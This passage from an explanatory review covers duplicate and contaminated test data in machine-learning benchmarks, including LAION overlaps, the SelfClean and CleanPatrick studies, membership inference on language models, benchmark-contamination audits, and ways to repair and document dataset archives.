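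Counting both kinds of match, LAION contained 10.67% of the OpenImages test images, 9.60% of those in TextCaps, 4.64% in ImageNet, 4.59% in COCO and 1.81% in Flickr30k.

To measure the effect, Ramos and colleagues used three tasks to compare scores on test images with and without a match. In the first, OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on LAION, classified ImageNet pictures without training on ImageNet's labels. In the second, ResNet50 classified them after training on ImageNet. In the third, OpenCLIP had to pick the right caption for each Flickr30k photograph from a list of 31,783.

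| Task | Match in the training data | Test images | Score on these | Score on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, classification | Identical | 271 | 60.2% | 54.2% |
| | At least near-identical | 2,281 | 67.7% | 53.5% |
| ResNet50, classification | Identical | 789 | 30.2% | 81.2% |
| | At least near-identical | 1,680 | 62.4% | 81.0% |
| OpenCLIP, captions | Identical | 200 per draw | 45.6% | 36.0% |
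| | Near-identical | 200 per draw | 34.9% | 33.1% |

ResNet50's low scores come from the identical copies with conflicting labels described earlier. The 1,680 images evidently include the 789 identical ones, so the other 891 are only near-identical. ResNet50 classified about 91% of these 891 correctly, 10 percentage points more than for images without a match. About 90% of the 891 had the same label as their match. Perhaps ImageNet's makers removed identical pictures within each class but not between classes. That would explain why the remaining identical copies have conflicting labels while most near-identical ones have the same label as their match.

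Leaving out all the matched images changes overall accuracy only slightly, lowering OpenCLIP's by 0.6 points and raising ResNet50's by 0.6. Nobody retrained the models without the matches, so some of the difference may reflect how hard the matched images are. Scores on random subsets of the same size show only how much a score varies by chance.

The caption scores varied less between draws for identical copies than for other photographs, and Ramos and colleagues suggest that this is because the model had been trained on the copies. A simpler explanation is that every draw of 200 identical copies contained mostly the same photographs, since by their figures only about 230 photographs in Flickr30k have an identical copy in LAION.

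### Ranking pairs for a person to check

A program can sort the pairs by similarity and let a person work down the list, instead of fixing a threshold. *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2024) introduces SelfClean, a tool that does this. It trains a network on the dataset itself, without labels, so that the features suit skin lesions or X-rays as well as everyday photographs. It then ranks all pairs by distance. The researchers estimate that this reduces inspection work by a factor of 5 to 50 compared with other methods.

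They tested it by planting altered copies in three datasets. On a set of X-rays, a planted pair ranked above a random other pair 98.5% of the time, but the average precision, a measure of how many pairs near the top of the list are real copies, was only 0.4%. With so many pairs, even a small fraction of unrelated pairs that look alike can outnumber the copies. On a set of everyday photographs, the average precision was 43.7%, compared with less than 0.1% for a perceptual hash.

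To test on real copies, *CleanPatrick* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2025) had medical crowd workers examine Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of 16,577 photographs of skin diseases. Its 137 million pairs were far too many to check, so the study showed workers each picture with only its nearest neighbour, then repeated the search among the pictures found to have a duplicate. If a picture's duplicates are always closer to it than any other picture is, this finds every group of duplicates and needs at most two judgments per picture. The search took ten rounds and found 3,556 near-duplicates, about 21% of the collection. Experts agreed with the crowd on 96% of the images they checked for near-duplicates and off-topic content.

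On these pairs, SelfClean ranked a duplicate above a non-duplicate 92% of the time, while a perceptual hash did no better than guessing. The comparison puts the hash at a disadvantage because it leaves out the easy cases, as every non-duplicate was already some picture's nearest neighbour. The features used to select the pairs also resemble SelfClean's. To check for bias, the team annotated 450 more pairs proposed by other methods. The pairs from the hash and another pixel-based method included no new duplicates. Those from a differently trained network included 17 new duplicates, and SelfClean ranked 13 of them among its top 5,000 pairs.

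Image similarity is much worse at finding images of the same lesion or patient than at finding duplicates. SelfClean's average precision was 28.4% for pairs of images showing the same skin lesion in one dataset and 7.5% for pairs of chest X-rays from the same patient. A hospital needs patient identifiers to keep a patient's images from appearing in both the training and test sets.

SelfClean also has an automatic mode, which estimates a cut-off from the distribution of distances. In Fitzpatrick17k it flagged about 14.8% near-duplicates, fewer than the crowd workers found later. Removing everything it flagged from the Fitzpatrick17k test data lowered a nearest-neighbour classifier's F1 score by 4.1 points and a linear classifier's by only 0.6, as one would expect if copies were the main cause. On ImageNet, both scores fell by 0.4 points.

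For test sets, they advise against the automatic mode. A person should confirm each problem, nobody should alter the labels, and the curators should report how many problems they found. Even then, using features to choose which pairs to inspect introduces some bias, because reviewers see only the copies that those features reveal.

### Asking the model whether it saw an example

When developers keep their training data secret, outsiders can't search it for copies and can only study the model. *Membership inference* is the attempt to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training data. The simplest version checks how high a probability the model assigns to the example, since training on a text raises its probability. This probability alone is not reliable evidence, because any language model assigns a high probability to a proverb, and a string of random letters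 remains improbable even after training on it once.

*Excess Separability* (2026) describes earlier tests on language models with up to 12 billion parameters, in which methods for detecting whether a text was in the training data barely beat guessing. The models had seen most texts only about once, and some of the supposedly unseen texts had near-duplicates in the training data. Other studies had reported better results, but they took the seen texts from before a certain date and the unseen ones from after it, and a classifier could tell those two groups apart without using the model.

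Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, removed that flaw. They paired 7,814 documents with others of similar type, length and difficulty, and chose one from each pair by coin toss. They then repeated a late stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, with the chosen documents inserted. The released model had trained on the same data in the same order without the insertions, so it showed how probable each document would otherwise have been.

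With this ideal comparison, a document inserted once ranked above an unseen one 77% of the time. But a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones. If one in ten of the tested documents had been in the training data, only about 30% of the flagged documents would have been in it. A refined score with a separate threshold for each type of document caught 31.4% of the inserted documents. However, nobody auditing a closed model has such a comparison model, and the methods that didn't use one performed close to chance.

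It is easier to tell whether a model trained on a whole set of documents than on a single one. An 80% chance of detection took 13 matched pairs with the ideal comparison and 87 with an earlier checkpoint of the same model. For models of tabular data, *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) argues that the whole dataset is the right unit to test, since these models are pretrained on collections of datasets.

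Benchmark audits are harder if the model saw only some of the questions. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, estimate the number of questions an audit needs for an 80% chance of detection at the 5% level as

$$m \approx \left(\frac{2.486}{\alpha\,e}\right)^2$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of questions the model has seen, and $e$ is the difference in average score between seen and unseen questions, in standard deviations of the unseen ones. If the scores are normally distributed and a seen question ranks above an unseen one 57% of the time, about the best that Banaei and colleagues found without a comparison model, $e$ is about 0.25. An audit then needs about 100 questions if the model saw the whole benchmark, but about 9,900 if it saw a tenth of it, which is more than most benchmarks contain. These numbers are only a guide, because audits planned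 with the formula missed their target in all nine cases that passed the researchers' validity checks.

False alarms are also common. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three methods for detecting whether a model was trained on a whole dataset. Across 25 models, only 201 of 335 results were correct. One method compares the benchmark with similar unseen text, so any other difference between the two can look like evidence of training. Another generates its own comparison text, but a benchmark is too small for it to do this well. In one group of tests, the third method flagged every dataset as training data and was wrong half the time.

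A negative result from such an audit is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark is clean, and a positive one may have another explanation. A model that recites the test verbatim, like the base model that continued with the next test questions and their answers, gives much better evidence of exposure, though a model that doesn't recite may still have seen the test.

### Ways to repair an archive

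Once curators know about a problem, they can repair the archive in several ways.

| Repair | What it fixes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Delete copies from the test set | Known copies | A smaller test set and new scores for old models |
| Delete copies from the training set | Known copies, with the test set unchanged | Retraining every model, on fewer cases |
| Replace copied test cases | Known copies, with the test set's size unchanged | New labelled cases, which may be harder or easier |
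| Redraw the split by group | Copies and shared sources, if the groups are known | Comparability with all old scores |
| Hide the test set | Training on the test answers, and some adaptive overfitting | Somebody has to run a scoring service |
| Renew the test set | Leakage into models trained before the new data existed | Repeated collection, and rerunning old models |

Deleting test cases is the easiest repair. If researchers have kept their models' predictions, they can compute the new scores without rerunning the models. Geier's cleaned version of Fashion-MNIST keeps the original file format, so existing programs work with it. Deletion noticeably reduces precision only when the test set is small. Removing the 67 copied series from PowerCons would leave 113 test cases and increase the standard error by about a quarter.

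Ramos and colleagues prefer to delete the copies from the training set, and would delete them from the test set only if that were impossible. Deleting from the training set leaves the test set unchanged, but researchers have to retrain every old model before they can compare it with a new one, which can be a lot of work. Barz and Denzler had to train all six networks they compared because they couldn't find a trained CIFAR model for any of them.

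Replacing duplicates requires new examples from the original source, labelled by the original rules. The CIFAR-100 labelling instructions were never public, so Barz and Denzler inferred them from the images and accepted some line drawings that the CIFAR-10 rules would have excluded. Replacing the duplicates that others have since found in ciFAIR would be hard, because the creators of Tiny Images, the source of both CIFAR datasets, have withdrawn it over offensive content and asked people to stop using it.

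Of these repairs, only redrawing the split prevents the training and test sets from sharing people or recordings while keeping most of the data. It works badly when there are few groups, as with the land parcels in S2Agri, and cannot work when each class comes from a single recording.

Withholding the test answers does not necessarily keep the test inputs out of training data. Researchers must submit their predictions for the COCO test images to a server for scoring, yet about 1.4% of those images have a near-identical picture in COCO's own training data, and others are in LAION. Renewing the test set avoids this if the cases are really new, but they can differ in difficulty from the old ones, as later rainfall data did in the Chronos study.

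If an archive has only a few exact copies, publishing a list of them and scoring models with and without them is probably enough, because continuity matters more than a small correction to the scores. A new split is justified when the training and test sets share recordings. After any repair, the curators should give the archive a new name or version number and run a few standard methods on both versions, so that readers can see how much the scores changed.

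### Whether researchers adopt the repairs

There seems to be no published count of how many papers still use the original CIFAR test sets or FB15k. The evidence above is mixed, since researchers took up FB15k-237 but not the ciFAIR leaderboard. A repair can also lose users because it is incomplete. The 2022 paper on image generators found duplicates in ciFAIR-10 and used the other new CIFAR-10 test set instead.

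A correction published under a new name is easy to overlook. Longjohn and colleagues describe the German Credit dataset, released in 1994 and used to predict whether a bank's customers are good credit risks. Its documentation mixes up the categories of eight variables. For example, the code listed for renting a home actually means living there rent-free. A statistician traced the original papers and donated a corrected version in 2019 under the name South German Credit, but the original has still been widely used.

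Corrections spread slowly outside machine learning too. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) reports that 1,989 of 2,082 officially corrected errors in EU law (95.5%) were still uncorrected in a legal dataset. This is only an analogy, since researchers may keep an old test set to compare results with earlier papers, a reason that doesn't apply to keeping errors in legal texts.

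### What repositories could record

Many checks fail because nobody wrote down where the cases came from. The six fields that Swelam and colleagues filled in for each UCR dataset would be a good start for a repository's own records:

- the publication or data release that the series come from;
- the task that the original study set, if any;
- what the series runs over, such as time, wavelength or position along an outline;
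- how the archive's labels relate to the original task;
- who made the split, and by what rule;
- whether the test set is independent of the training set.

They allowed "unknown" as an answer, together with a note of what was missing. That is more useful than a plausible guess.

These fields describe a whole dataset, but splitting by group requires a code for every case that identifies the person, device, recording or specimen it came from. The code need not reveal anyone's name. A program could then check any proposed split for shared sources, and researchers who pool and resample the data could keep all of a person's cases on the same side of a split.

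The record should also list known overlaps, both within the dataset and with other datasets. Each entry should give the search method and threshold, because "no duplicates found" means little if the search covered only identical files. Longjohn and colleagues also recommend a new version number whenever a file changes, an explanation of the change, links to related datasets and a person to contact. Even very small datasets can have versions that differ without anyone noticing. For years, researchers used several copies of Iris, a famous table of flower measurements, with different values for a few flowers, so published scores on it are not all comparable.

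OpenML lets people mark columns that a model must not use, such as identification numbers, but Tschalzev and colleagues point out that this information is often missing or incomplete. They want repositories to supply a default validation procedure and the score of a strong baseline for each dataset. Some general repositories, including Zenodo, store data without reviewing it. A benchmark repository could instead require the source, split rule and group identifiers before it accepts a dataset, while the people who collected the data are still available to answer questions.
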